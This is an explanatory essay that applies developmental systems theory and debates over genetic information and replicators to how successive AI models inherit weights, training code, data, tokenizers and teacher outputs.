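# Developmental systems theory and extended inheritance in AI model lineages

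## How one AI model succeeds another, and what developmental systems theory claims

Developmental systems theory is a position in biology and the philosophy of biology about how organisms develop, what they inherit and what evolves. Its proponents hold that development and heredity depend on many interacting resources, including genes, and that none of them contains a plan for the rest. On this view, a young animal inherits its parents' DNA along with the chemistry of the egg, a place to grow, food, warmth and often care.

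Laboratories release AI models in series, or lineages, in which each new model resembles the last in some ways and differs from it in others. Several things pass from one model to the next, including numerical parameters, program code, data, hardware, text that older models produced, and the working habits of the people who do the training. It is hard to judge whether a theory about organisms describes such a series, or only supplies a vocabulary for it, without knowing how people make the models.

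### What a model consists of and how training changes it

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, large mathematical functions that consist of many simple units called neurons. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, give the standard formula for one unit:

y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

The unit multiplies each input xᵢ by a number wᵢ, adds the products and a constant b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function f to the sum to produce its output y. Training changes the numbers w and b, which across all units are commonly called the model's *weights*. A large model has billions of them. The *architecture* is how the weights are arranged, that is, the number of units, the number of layers, and the connections between units. Two models with the same architecture can behave quite differently because their weights differ.

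A language model also needs a *tokenizer*, a program that cuts text into words or fragments of words (tokens) and gives each one a number, because the model's network can take in only numbers. Developers normally choose a tokenizer before training begins. Changing it afterwards is awkward because the weights have adapted to how the original one cuts up text.

At the start of training the weights are small random values. A computer's random number generator supplies them, and the *random seed* is the number that sets the generator going: the same seed yields the same starting weights, and another seed yields others. The seed often also fixes the order in which the network meets its data. From there a procedure called gradient descent adjusts each weight, which Erden and Faltings write as α, by the rule

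α_new = α − γ · dC/dα

Here C is the cost, the average mismatch between the network's outputs and the desired outputs over the training examples. The derivative dC/dα is the rate at which the cost would rise if that one weight increased slightly, and γ, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Each step moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the cost, and training repeats the step a very large number of times.

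Developers train language models in stages. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This stage uses most of the data and usually most of the computing. The resulting model continues a passage fluently but is a poor assistant. In *post-training*, developers make it a better one by training it on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. *Fine-tuning* is the broader term for training an existing network further on a smaller, narrower set of data. It makes up much of post-training, and outsiders also fine-tune models whose weights a laboratory has published. The *training recipe* consists of the code, settings, data mixture and order of stages. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at some moment in training. Engineers keep checkpoints in case training crashes, but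 they can also start another model from one.

### Two ways of making a successor

Suppose a laboratory has a model A and wants a better model B. It can use *continued training*, which means loading a checkpoint of A and training it further with new data or a new objective, so that B starts with all of A's weights. B usually keeps A's architecture and tokenizer too, because the weights are of little use without them. The laboratory can also train B *from scratch*, running a revised training recipe from new random weights without copying any of A's.

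In continued training, B's weights are a modified copy of A's, but B may not keep A's abilities. This complicates the obvious analogy in which the weights are the genome and everything else is environment. Erden and Faltings explain that when a network trains on a new task, gradient descent reduces only the error on that task and nothing preserves the older abilities, so performance on the old task drops sharply. Machine learning researchers usually call this catastrophic forgetting; Erden and Faltings prefer "destructive adaptation" because training actively overwrites the old knowledge. A network that learns both tasks together, or replays the old data while learning the new, keeps both abilities, so a lack of room in the network cannot explain the loss. What B retains of A may therefore depend on whether B inherits some of A's data along with its weights. Erden and Faltings also write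 that existing knowledge offers little benefit to later learning unless the tasks are highly similar. That seems too strong for language models, since developers widely fine-tune one pretrained network for very different uses.

When model B is trained from scratch, none of its weights are copied from its predecessor, A. If B still shares A's tone, typical mistakes or habits of refusal, the cause must be something else that persisted or that affected both models: the data, the training recipe, the tokenizer, the instructions given to human raters, the engineers themselves, or text by A that ended up in B's training data. Anyone who regards weights as the only hereditary material would have to say that B does not descend from A. One could accept that conclusion and treat B as a new product from the same factory, like the next model of a car, but the resemblance between A and B would still need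 to be explained.

*Distillation* falls between the two. Developers train a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an older one, the teacher. The student may learn from text the teacher generated, or from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. It can have a different architecture and random starting weights, so it can learn the teacher's behaviour without reusing any of its weights. Laboratories can also combine the routes, for instance by pretraining a network from scratch and then post-training it on an older model's answers.

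### From Lorenz's instincts to the developmental system

Students of animal behaviour spent much of the twentieth century on the related question of which traits come from an organism's inherited nature and which from its circumstances. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, the founders of ethology, at first drew a sharp line between the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), they counted a behaviour as innate if it was constant in form, typical of the species, able to develop in socially isolated animals, and complete the first time an animal performed it, without practice. They tested for this with the deprivation experiment. For example, if a songbird raised from the egg without hearing its own species sang the normal song the following spring, they would count the song as innate.

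The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this reasoning in 1953. He argued that a deprivation experiment shows only that the trait does not need the factor the experimenter withheld. It cannot show that the trait is innate without qualification, since an isolated animal still has surroundings, a body and its own activity to develop with. Kohn (2024), in *A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954*, traces the quarrel to a rivalry between Lorenz and T. C. Schneirla, who had supervised Lehrman's doctorate, and describes the small conference that brought the disputants together in 1954. Tinbergen largely accepted Lehrman's criticism. By 1963 he was calling the word "innate" "heuristically harmful" and agreed that the result of a deprivation experiment has to be stated negatively. Lehrman's point applies fairly well to machine learning. An engineer who removes one dataset from training and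 finds a trait unchanged has learned that the trait does not require that dataset, but not that it resides in the architecture.

Gilbert Gottlieb's experiments with mallard ducklings became the best-known illustration of Lehrman's argument. Newly hatched ducklings strongly prefer the call with which a mallard mother leads her brood from the nest, even if they hatched from eggs kept in isolation. The preference looks innate by Lorenz's early criteria, but ducklings begin to vocalise before they hatch, and Gottlieb suspected that they were learning from their own voices. As Grossi, Duchesne and Maney (2026) recount in *Developmental and dynamic systems*, he prevented isolated embryos from vocalising, and the preference for the maternal call vanished. When he played a chicken's call to such embryos, they came to prefer that call. Gottlieb (1982), in *Development of species identification in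 ducklings*, reported that the normal preference appears only if the embryo hears its own contact call at four notes per second.

The embryo's voice also protects the preference once it exists. Harshaw, Tourgeman and Lickliter (2008), in *Stimulus Contingency and the Malleability of Species-Typical Auditory Preferences in Northern Bobwhite*, note that Gottlieb needed 11 to 30 hours of a chicken call to disrupt the preference of ducklings that could vocalise, while the same exposure completely shifted the preference of silenced birds to the chicken call. Gottlieb described this as canalization, the buffering of development so that a trait comes out much the same despite disturbances, though here an experience provided the buffering rather than a gene. Harshaw and colleagues then overcame the buffering more quickly in quail chicks. Of 40 untrained chicks, 28 preferred their own species' maternal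 call, compared with only 13 of 37 that had heard five minutes of another species' call played in response to their own peeping. Chicks that heard the same playback at moments unrelated to their peeping kept the usual preference, so the outcome depended on how the exposure related to the chick's own activity as well as on its amount.

In 1965, Lorenz conceded that no trait is innate in itself and applied the distinction between innate and acquired to information instead. An ostrich hatches with calluses where its legs will later press on the ground, and he argued that the advance "knowledge" of those pressure points must be in the genome, put there by natural selection. Susan Oyama criticized this way of speaking in *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985). According to *Developmental Systems Theory* (Griffiths and Hochman, 2015), she argued that what any single factor means for the finished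 organism depends on its role in the larger system. Talk of genetic information had let biologists accept that genes and environment always interact while still treating genes as controlling development.

The biologist Conrad Waddington used "developmental system" in 1952 for an organism's genes and their products interacting in development. In 1992 Donald Ford and Richard Lerner gave the title *Developmental Systems Theory* to a programme for developmental psychology. In 1994 the philosopher Paul Griffiths and the psychologist Russell Gray applied the phrase to Oyama's earlier critique, and it has mostly kept that sense in the philosophy of biology.

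### The three claims

In developmental systems theory, a developmental resource is anything that interacts with a developing system and helps produce the traits typical of its lineage. The developmental matrix is all the resources available to a new generation, along with their arrangement. The parity thesis is that any sense of "information" or "coding" that applies to genes also applies to other developmental resources. Extended inheritance is the view that offspring inherit every resource that reliably recurs and shapes development, whether or not it is a gene. Griffiths and Gray argue in *The Developmental Systems Perspective* that the unit that evolves is the life cycle that the whole matrix rebuilds in each generation.

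Parity allows causes to play different roles. Griffiths and Gray accept that genes have a unique role as templates for proteins, but they deny that this role makes genes the form and everything else mere material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inheritance Systems* (2012) classes the theory's view of inheritance as "holistic". The theory differs both from the view that genes are the only channel of inheritance and from the view that there are several separate channels. Its proponents think the resources depend on one another too closely to be divided that way. For example, the duckling's call recurs in every generation and shapes a trait typical of the species, but it does so only in an embryo whose earlier development has built a working voice and ears.

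### Developmental biology in writing on AI

The most direct use of developmental biology in recent AI research is Erden and Faltings's proposal for designing better systems. They compare present-day machine learning with the Modern Synthesis, the dominant twentieth-century theory of evolution, which joined Darwinian selection to Mendelian genetics. They argue that both treat adaptation as a slow search by small steps and ignore the internal structure of whatever is adapting. Evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how developmental mechanisms shape evolution, filled that gap for biologists, and Erden and Faltings want it to do the same for AI. They present two designs. The first uses regulatory connections, modelled on the switches that turn genes on and off, so that a system can keep different responses for different conditions instead of having to settle on a single compromise.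 The second generates variants of its own parts, keeps those that work, and links the parts by simple signals.

These are ideas about how a single system should learn. Erden and Faltings warn against matching populations, organisms and genotypes one by one with items in machine learning, and they distinguish their proposal from the idea that AI systems should evolve a genome and express it. They are not writing about what a successor model receives from its predecessor. Evolutionary developmental biology is also distinct from developmental systems theory. Griffiths and Gray, who reject the assumption that developmental systems arise from genes alone, complain that most evolutionary developmental biologists still make it.

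Other writers apply evolution to the training of a single model rather than to a series of models. In a companion paper, *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025), Erden and Faltings suggest that the random starting weights form a pool of variation, from which gradient descent amplifies the useful patterns and weakens the rest. They add that the process cannot generate new variation on top of what it has already built without disrupting it, so the likeness to evolution is partial. The linguists van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro prefer evolution to learning as a description of how language models acquire their abilities.

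A developmental approach need not involve evolution. Trott argues in *How a model got its weights* that tests of a finished model reveal little about how training produced its weights, and that researchers should follow models through training as developmental psychologists follow infants. This is closer in spirit to Lehrman and Gottlieb, though it too concerns the history of an individual model.

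*Machine Zygote* (2026) studies heredity in an artificial agent with two parents. A compact hereditary state develops into a richer working state through regulatory dynamics and a fixed rule of differentiation, an approach that follows work on artificial embryos dating back at least to the early 2000s. The experiment crosses the parents in all combinations, swaps their roles, and measures the "newborn" before it has learned anything. It also replaces one parent while holding every random background variable fixed. This cleanly isolates what a parent contributes, but the designers decided in advance which part of the system would count as hereditary. Nobody has made that decision for a real model lineage, and no published work appears to have used developmental systems theory by name to address it.

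## Do weights, recipes or data contain the plan of a model?

In 1961 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and, separately, the geneticists François Jacob and Jacques Monod began to describe the genome as a program. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) distinguish two meanings of "program". A developmental program is the regular series of steps an embryo goes through towards a typical outcome, and this series is what needs explaining. A genetic program would be a set of instructions in the DNA that explains these steps. Developmental systems theorists accept the developmental program but not the genetic one.

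The program view seems easier to defend for AI models than for organisms, because a laboratory trains a model by running a program. Some people, however, locate a model's identity in its dataset rather than its training code, and others write of "neural DNA" inside the trained network. The argument against the genetic program applies to the code, the dataset and the trained network, though more strongly to some than to others.

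### Information as correlation

Those who single out genes usually argue that genes carry information, while everything else supplies materials or suitable conditions. In the mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, information is a matter of correlation. Shea (2013), in *Inherited Representations are Read in Development*, gives the condition as

P(G | F) > P(G)

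One fact carries information about another if it makes the other more probable. In this sense, smoke carries information about fire, and a gene variant carries information about eye colour.

Correlations of this kind depend on background conditions. If a doorbell's wiring is sound, its ringing carries information about whether somebody is pressing the button. The wiring is then a channel condition, a factor treated as fixed. If the button is stuck down and the wiring works only now and then, the ringing carries information about the wiring instead.

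Griffiths and Gray applied this point to genes in 1994. If the environment is held fixed, genetic differences carry information about how organisms turn out. If the genome is held fixed instead, for instance by planting cuttings of one shrub in different soils, differences in soil carry information about the shrubs in the same sense. Shea, who defends a special role for genes, accepts this argument in *Developmental Systems Theory Formulated as a Claim about Inherited Representations* (2011). The mathematics does not determine which factor is the source and which belongs to the channel.

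An invented case makes the dependence exact. Suppose a plant has two genotypes, A and B, and grows in either sand or clay, with all four combinations equally common. It grows tall if it is A in sand or B in clay, and otherwise stays short. Writing I for mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another,

I(genotype; height | soil) = I(soil; height | genotype) = 1 bit

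I(genotype; height) = I(soil; height) = 0 bits

Someone who knows both a plant's genotype and its soil can work out its height, but neither fact alone helps predict it.

The argument shows less than its advocates sometimes suggest. It shows that a factor carries correlational information only against a background, and that source and background can change places, but not that the two carry equal amounts. If plants of genotype A grew tall in any soil and plants of genotype B stayed short in any soil, one could still treat the soil as the source, but it would carry no information about height. How much each factor contributes, and how finely it controls the outcome (its causal specificity), has to be measured.

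### The dataset and the recipe

James Betker, who was then training generative models at OpenAI, argued in a blog post that the dataset determines a model's behaviour and "nothing else" does (jbetker, 2023, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*). He reported that nearly every model with enough weights converges to the same point if it trains on the same dataset for long enough. In his account, large convolutional networks produced the same images as transformers, which have a quite different architecture. Models that generate an image piece by piece also produced the same images as diffusion models, which start from noise and gradually remove it. Betker concluded that names such as ChatGPT and Claude refer to datasets rather than weights.

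Betker's post contains no measurements, but suppose its observation is right: with the dataset fixed, varying the architecture and settings made hardly any difference to the output. The parity argument does not undermine that finding, because even if we treat architecture as the source, it carries little information over the range Betker explored. But the finding does not justify the further claim that "nothing else" matters. The post names two channel conditions, enough weights and enough training time, and when these are not met, size and time matter a great deal. Another condition is a training procedure that works, which is easy to overlook in a laboratory where most procedures do.

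The order of the data matters too, according to Naomi Saphra, a researcher who studies how language models change during training. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she recalls training networks on informal social media text as a student. A natural approach was to begin with tidier prose, such as the *Wall Street Journal*, and switch later, but starting with an easy task turned out to be "poison" at larger scale. One could count the order as part of the dataset, but then the dataset would include part of the training recipe.

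Saphra also holds that small events early in training can affect a model in ways it never recovers from, and that chance differences between runs affect how models generalize. Both this view and Betker's could be right, though they seem to contradict each other, because two networks can match their training data equally well and still respond differently to inputs unlike anything in it.

The claim that the dataset determines the model fits chat assistants less well than image generators. During reinforcement learning, an assistant generates its own training examples, and a scoring procedure rates them. The data therefore depend on the current weights and the scoring rule, so there is no complete dataset beforehand that could determine the result.

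The training recipe is the candidate that most resembles a program, because much of it consists of explicit instructions that people can read and a computer executes in order. Mitchell and Cheney deny that the genome has this form. But the instructions describe how to train the model, and most of what it learns depends on the data. The same code produces very different models from French novels and from medical records. One can treat the recipe as the plan only by holding fixed the data files (the recipe sets only their proportions), the random seed, and the numerical behaviour of the hardware and software. Laboratories often keep most of these fixed while they adjust a recipe, which may be why the recipe can look like the source of every improvement.

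### Weights as a finished model and as a plan for the next

The claim that the plan is in the weights is strongest when it concerns the finished model. Anyone who copies a weights file and loads it into suitable software gets a model that behaves very much like the original. This requires only the same architecture, tokenizer and standing instructions from the developer, and similar numerical precision and sampling settings. The user's prompt also carries information about the output when the weights are held fixed. But the same software can run thousands of models that differ only in their weights, so almost everything that distinguishes those models must be in the weights.

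Weights determine a model's behavior more fully than DNA determines an organism. A genome does nothing without a cell, and genetically identical animals develop differently even in tightly controlled surroundings. But a plan normally exists before the thing it guides, and finished weights exist only after training ends, so copying a weights file is more like copying an adult animal than copying its genome.

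The other claim is that the weights of model A are the plan of its successor, B. In continued training they may come close to this, if the new data, the objective and the amount of further training are held fixed. If B trains from scratch without any of A's outputs, A's weights play no part in making it. They would still carry correlational information about B, because both models learned from much the same text, just as one sister's eye colour carries information about the other's. This makes correlation a poor test of heredity.

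### What "neural DNA" refers to

The main proposals about the DNA of neural networks locate it somewhere other than the weights. In *Neural Genomics of AI Foundation Models*, Das (2025) calls weights, activations and outputs "mere epiphenomena of training" and places the genome in a model's latent geometry, which is how its internal representation of an input changes from layer to layer. Das describes this geometry with three quantities called spectral curvature, thermodynamic length and belief gradients. But the geometry arises when a network with particular weights processes particular inputs, so copying the weights and supplying the same inputs reproduces it. It is therefore hard to see how the geometry could be a more basic hereditary material than the weights.

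Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compute their version from a model's answers. Each model f receives a short list of numbers, τ, and for any two models these must satisfy

c₁·d(f₁, f₂) ≤ ‖τ₁ − τ₂‖ ≤ c₂·d(f₁, f₂)

where d measures how differently the two models respond and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. In practice, Wu and colleagues put 600 prompts from six benchmark datasets to 305 models. A separate network turned each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and a random projection compressed the results. The comparisons revealed relationships between models that nobody had documented, so the method is useful for tracing ancestry.

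The biological vocabulary adds less than it seems to. Wu and colleagues use "inheritance" to mean that a small change to a model leaves its DNA nearly unchanged, and "genetic determinism" to mean that models with similar DNA behave similarly. Both follow from the inequality, because the DNA is by definition a compressed record of behaviour. The proof that such DNA exists relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about compressing any finite set of points while roughly preserving the distances between them. The same proof would therefore give DNA to anything with numerical scores, such as 305 restaurants rated on 600 questions.

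*PhyloLM* (2024) treats a model as a population, prompts as genes, and the tokens that the model produces in reply as alleles (variants of a gene), some of which are more common than others. Here too, the "genes" are features of behaviour that the researcher chooses. Similar outputs are evidence that two models share ancestors or data, but the outputs need not be what passed between them.

### Why a complete set of weights may not explain a model

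Even where the weights contain everything needed to run a model, they may not reveal why it works as it does. Saphra argues this in *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in The Gradient. The title refers to methods that examine only a network's final state and ignore how training produced it. The essay opens with the example of a small bird feeding a cuckoo chick. For centuries Europeans thought the bird was a generous host, and it is difficult to recognize that the bird is being tricked without knowing the evolutionary history.

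Parts of a neural network can be similarly misleading. In some networks that classify images, individual neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that performance improves when researchers intervene during training to keep such neurons from forming, although an observer would naturally suppose that the network needs them. The neurons may be vestigial, left over from an early stage of training. Switching one off in the finished network would not show whether the network needs it, because removing any neuron with strong connections to the rest causes some damage. Observing when a structure forms during training can help show what it does. In one kind of language model, an internal structure appeared immediately before the model began to improve quickly on difficult points of grammar, which suggests that the two are linked.

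Kendiukhov (2025) reviews a growing body of such work under the name of developmental interpretability. This work is compatible with the claim that copied weights reproduce a model, but it shows that someone can have the weights without understanding them. Saphra also cautions against overstating how much history matters, since some early events turn out to make no difference even where one expects them to.

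### Seven meanings of parity

Much of the argument over whether genes are "on a par" with other resources arises because the phrase is vague. Stegmann (2012), in *Varieties of Parity*, distinguishes seven claims. The weakest, interactionism, is that development needs both genes and other factors, which hardly anyone disputes. Causal indistinctness, the claim that genes and other factors contribute in the same way, is plainly false. When a cell copies DNA, the existing strand determines which base comes next, while the enzyme joins bases of any kind. Griffiths and his co-author Robin Knight rejected causal indistinctness as a parody of their position.

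*Millean parity* takes its name from John Stuart Mill, who thought there was no deep difference between a cause and a mere condition. The philosopher Kenneth Waters replied that some causes are the actual difference makers in a given population. A bacterium contains many different DNA templates but only one sort of RNA polymerase, the enzyme that makes RNA from them, so only the templates account for the differences among its RNA molecules. By this standard, the privileged cause in AI depends on what a laboratory varies. The data make the difference if it trains ten models with the same code on ten data mixtures, while the architecture does if it trains networks of ten sizes on one mixture.

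Stegmann doubts that biologists who say something "determines" a sequence mean that it is the difference maker. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added an artificial RNA made of one repeated base to a cell-free mixture and obtained chains of one repeated amino acid. The products did not differ from one another, yet the experimenters concluded that the RNA acted as a template. Stegmann also doubts *Millean capriciousness*, the view that only practical interests decide which cause scientists pick out. Biologists look for a factor that varies and explains a particular contrast, such as why the cell added adenine rather than another base.

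The three remaining claims are closer to what the theory's defenders intend. According to the *no-dichotomies view*, resources do not divide into one group that has all the information, copying and control and another that has none. *Informational parity* is the familiar conditional claim about "information" and "coding", which leaves open whether genes carry information in any workable sense. Stegmann finds no account of information that clearly applies to genes alone, but on some accounts very few other factors qualify. According to *distributive parity*, for each role that a gene plays, some non-genetic factor somewhere plays it too, and the reverse. The reverse is false, since nucleic acids do not perform every chemical job that proteins do. The combination of roles that DNA plays also appears to be unique.

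An early automatic loom wove its pattern from punched cards, and each step depended on the next card rather than on earlier steps. Stegmann thinks DNA templates exercise this sort of control. Training data do not control training in this way, although the network also receives them in sequence, one batch after another. In gradient descent, each update depends on the current weights as well as the current batch, so the same batch will change a network differently at the tenth step and at the ten-thousandth.

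### Which resources carry inherited representations?

A stronger notion of information than correlation might still single out a few resources. Maynard Smith argued in 2000 that a gene carries information about the outcome for which natural selection favoured it. Unlike a correlation, this kind of information can be wrong, for instance when the environment has changed. Shea thinks the account still covers too many resources. A mallard embryo's calls, which shape its later preference, also have an evolved function, so they would qualify too.

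To narrow the field, Shea requires a consumer, a system whose function is to respond to different signals with different outputs. In the formal version of the account, a signal of type R represents a condition C if four things are true:

- a consumer responds to a range of signals, including R, with a range of outputs that each have their own evolved function;
- R carries correlational information that C holds;
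- this correlation helps to explain why the system exists;
- C is the condition, specific to R, under which the resulting output succeeds.

Shea illustrates this with honeybees. A dance of three vertical waggles sends the watching bees 250 metres towards the sun, and their flight succeeds if there is nectar there. In heredity, an episode of natural selection produces the signal, DNA carries it down the generations, and each developing organism uses it. This account works only if DNA has the function of transmitting whatever traits selection has favoured, which Shea calls a metafunction. The evidence for this function includes the cell's machinery for proofreading and repairing DNA. Single-celled organisms also have this machinery, so it cannot exist only to protect copying between the cells of one body.

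The result is a weaker parity thesis, that some non-genetic resources, but by no means all, do what makes genes special. Shea sorts recurring resources into nested classes. For each class, the table gives examples that belong to it but to no higher class. The last column extends the scheme to AI, which Shea does not discuss.

| Highest class reached | Shea's biological examples | AI resources that seem to belong here |
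|---|---|---|
| Has a function in development | Shells used by hermit crabs; vitamin C in primates' food | Electric power, cooling |
| Also causes differences that descendants inherit | A pheromone that persists in fire ant colonies; local song in cowbirds | A reused tokenizer; text by old models that reaches new training data by accident |
| Also has the function of transmitting selected traits | DNA; probably some chemical marks on chromatin, the packaging of DNA, and human imitation | Training code under version control; distillation; some curated datasets |

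The extension assumes that a laboratory's choices count as selection. This seems reasonable when engineers try several variants, score the resulting models and keep what worked. But engineers also make changes by reasoning alone, and Shea's account doesn't cover functions that come from someone's intention without a history of trials.

Training code plausibly belongs in the top class. Version control software, which records every change to a program, is designed to preserve any change developers accept, whatever it does. Improvements can accumulate, which they cannot do when a population of birds simply replaces one preferred habitat with another. There is also a fairly clear consumer, the training software, which its designers built to accept many different settings and return correspondingly different networks. The processes of biological development are messier, and the philosopher Peter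 Godfrey-Smith called it "adventurous" to treat them all as a single reader of genes.

Suppose engineers keep a low learning rate because earlier networks became unstable at higher ones. On Shea's account, the setting would represent such networks as unstable above that rate and carry an instruction to train the next one below it. The representation would be false for a new architecture that stayed stable at higher rates. A setting that engineers keep only because nobody has reconsidered it would represent nothing, like a gene that spreads only because it is near a useful one on the chromosome.

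Distillation resembles Shea's example of human imitation. Children copy even the unnecessary details of a demonstrated action, while chimpanzees do only what gets the result. Shea suggests that the human habit evolved to transmit practices whose benefits no individual can check. A student network that learns to match all of its teacher's probabilities, including those for unlikely answers, also copies details without testing whether they are useful. Developers use distillation to pass on whatever the teacher can do.

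It is harder to tell whether weights carry inherited representations. In continued training, they clearly cause differences that descendants inherit. But engineers save checkpoints largely as insurance against crashes, and checks for copying errors protect files of every kind. So, unlike Shea with DNA repair, we cannot rule out the rival explanation that this machinery serves a purpose within a single training run. The case is stronger for a base model that a laboratory publishes for others to build on. The answer may therefore depend on why somebody kept the weights.

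### The genome as a generative model

Mitchell and Cheney reverse the comparison and use machine learning to explain the genome. They start from the autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. One trained on pictures of horses has to compress what horses have in common into a few numbers, called latent variables. A *variational* autoencoder stores probability distributions instead of exact values, so its decoder can produce new horses that differ in detail. In their analogy, evolution is the encoder, DNA sequences are the latent variables, and development is the decoder that turns them into a new animal.

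This view fits several facts better than the blueprint metaphor. The genome is too small to specify the position and type of every cell. Most traits depend on many genetic variants, and most variants affect several traits, yet breeders can change one trait while leaving others mostly unchanged. Similarly, some face-generating networks let users change age or expression separately, even though no single latent variable represents either.

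Mitchell and Cheney find the developmental systems view of the genome as a "resource" too vague to build models with, and they accept calling the genome a store of information about the organism. They grant that proteins in the egg set the starting conditions for decoding, but add that the previous generation's genome directed their production. A developmental systems theorist can answer that the earlier genome also worked inside an egg, and that no genome acted alone, however far back one goes. The analogy between the genome and a model's latent variables gives this answer some support, because latent variables yield a horse only with the decoder that trained alongside them. The decoder is therefore a channel condition, meaning it must be in place for the variables to carry their information. In development the decoder also changes as it works, because embryos keep making new types of cell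 that read the genome differently.

Mitchell and Cheney compare a trained network to what a whole species has inherited, and the network's outputs to individual organisms. Their analogy therefore does not imply that a model's weights are the genome of the next model. They also note that an animal inherits a compressed model that evolution has already encoded in its genome, whereas each new machine learning model trains afresh on a large body of data. That contrast holds for training from scratch but not for continued training.

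## What is copied from one model generation to the next

A biologist can give up the idea of a genetic program and still treat genes as special, because cells copy them and changes in them appear in the copies. The zoologist Richard Dawkins built a general account of evolution on this point in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He used the word *replicator* for anything that leaves copies of itself and passes its changes on to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Dawkins gave two reasons why whole organisms are not replicators. Sexual reproduction breaks up each organism's combination of characteristics after one generation, and organisms do not pass on changes in their structure. A stick insect that reproduces without a mate has daughters almost identical to her, but if she loses a leg, her daughters still hatch with all six legs.

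The ethologist Patrick Bateson made fun of this way of thinking in a 1978 review. If an animal is a gene's way of making another gene, he wrote, one could equally call a gene a nest's way of making another nest. Dawkins answered that a mutation in a gene reappears in later copies, whereas an odd twig in one nest has no effect on the nests the chicks will build.

Griffiths and Gray turned Bateson's joke into an argument that DNA replicates only as part of a larger system, because a cell needs enzymes, energy and raw materials to copy it. The system rebuilds its other parts by the same process. Things other than genes can also pass on changes. Some birds nest in the kind of place where they hatched, so a pair that settles somewhere unusual may have descendants that nest there for generations, with no change in their genes.

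Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, criticizes both Dawkins and Griffiths and Gray. Against Dawkins, he argues that a replicator need not control or program anything, and that "replicatee" would often be a better word. Griffiths and Gray allow two answers to the question of what replicates. If a replicator must have the power to replicate itself, only the whole life cycle qualifies, but in a sexual species each individual's life cycle combines contributions from two parents and never repeats exactly, so it cannot persist for selection to favour. If a replicator need only recur reliably in development, then thumbs and stomachs are replicators too, and the word distinguishes very little.

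Godfrey-Smith thinks the two sides are partly explaining different things. One is how each generation rebuilds a complex organism, and he agrees that the whole developmental system is the right thing to study for this. The other is how differences between parents reappear as differences between their offspring, which is what the concept of a replicator is suited to explain.

Mameli, in *The inheritance of features*, similarly distinguishes inheriting a feature, such as having four limbs, from inheriting a difference, such as being taller than average. He says the assumption that offspring resemble their parents because of some material passed on at conception goes back to Hippocrates and Aristotle. DNA is the modern candidate for this material. Mameli thinks the assumption fails for features, because the resemblance also requires nongenetic factors to recur or persist. He calls the resulting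 theory "pluralistic (but not holistic)". Anyone who thinks a model inherits only a weights file, handed over when training starts, is making the same assumption about AI.

### Where the resources come from

Griffiths and Gray sort developmental resources by origin. The table gives examples from organisms and extends the scheme to AI models, which they did not discuss.

| Origin | In organisms | In model lineages | Reason |
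|---|---|---|---|
| Persists whatever the lineage does | Gravity, sunlight | Chips, electric power | Suppliers would provide them if this lineage had never existed |
| The population generates it collectively | A termite mound | Public text | Millions of people wrote it, and models from many laboratories have added to it |
| Parents supply it | DNA, the chemistry of the egg, incubation | A laboratory's code and cleaned data; earlier models used as teachers or graders | The laboratory built them for earlier models, or they are earlier models, and it uses them again on the successor |
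| The developing system generates it | A mallard embryo's calls | Checkpoints within a training run; a model's own answers during reinforcement learning | The run produces them and its later steps may depend on them |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Chips are not as independent of model lineages as sunlight is of plants, because demand for AI influences which chips manufacturers design, though any one lineage has only a small effect. Engineers may have written a laboratory's code without help from the earlier model, so the code is parental only if the parent includes the laboratory. An earlier model that writes answers for its successor to imitate, or scores the successor's attempts, is parental on any reading. A checkpoint also becomes parental when engineers start another model from it.

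### Testing for copies

Knowing where a resource comes from does not show whether it can transmit a change. Godfrey-Smith's definition of a *replicate*, which applies outside biology, helps answer that question. Y is a replicate of X if the two are similar in some relevant way and X contributed to producing Y in a way that accounts for the similarity. For example, a photocopier does the copying, but the original page determines which words appear on the copy. The definition suggests testing for replication by altering X and checking whether the change reappears in Y. The result depends on the kind of change, since a photocopier reproduces an added word but not a change in the thickness of the paper.

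If someone adds an invented word to model A's tokenizer as a single token, and the laboratory reuses the tokenizer file for model B, B's tokenizer will contain the word too, whether B trains from scratch or continues from A's weights. But some laboratories may build a new tokenizer for B by running a script that finds common fragments in a fresh sample of text, and then the invented word disappears. A tokenizer built this way recurs, as a thumb does, because the things that produce it recur. A change to the script would therefore carry over to the next model, even though a change to the tokenizer itself does not.

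A change to the tokenizer may not affect B's behaviour, even if B reuses that tokenizer. A token that never occurs in the training data may make no noticeable difference, and Godfrey-Smith allows for replicators that are permanently neutral in this way. Other changes are very harmful when B continues training from A's weights. For example, swapping the numbers for two common words makes B process each word as if it were the other, at least until further training corrects the weights.

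A data filter is a program that discards unsuitable documents, such as web pages with too few complete sentences. If an engineer raises the filter's threshold and the laboratory uses the same filter for B, the higher threshold carries over. The documents that pass through the filter need a separate test. A document that the engineer deletes by hand from A's cleaned dataset will still be missing if B trains on a copy of that dataset, but it may come back if the laboratory runs the filter on a new collection of web pages.

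Bugs in training code are copied from one model generation to the next until somebody notices and fixes them. Suppose the code for model A cuts off the last sentence of every document. Version control preserves the bug in the code for its successor, model B, unless an engineer repairs it. Engineers find obvious bugs soonest, and a bug with subtle effects may last for many generations.

Repairing the code does not always remove the bug's effects. If B trains from scratch with the repaired code, it learns from complete documents. If it continues from A's weights, it starts with whatever A learned from the shortened ones, perhaps a tendency to end its answers abruptly. A later model can therefore inherit the faulty line and its effect on behaviour separately.

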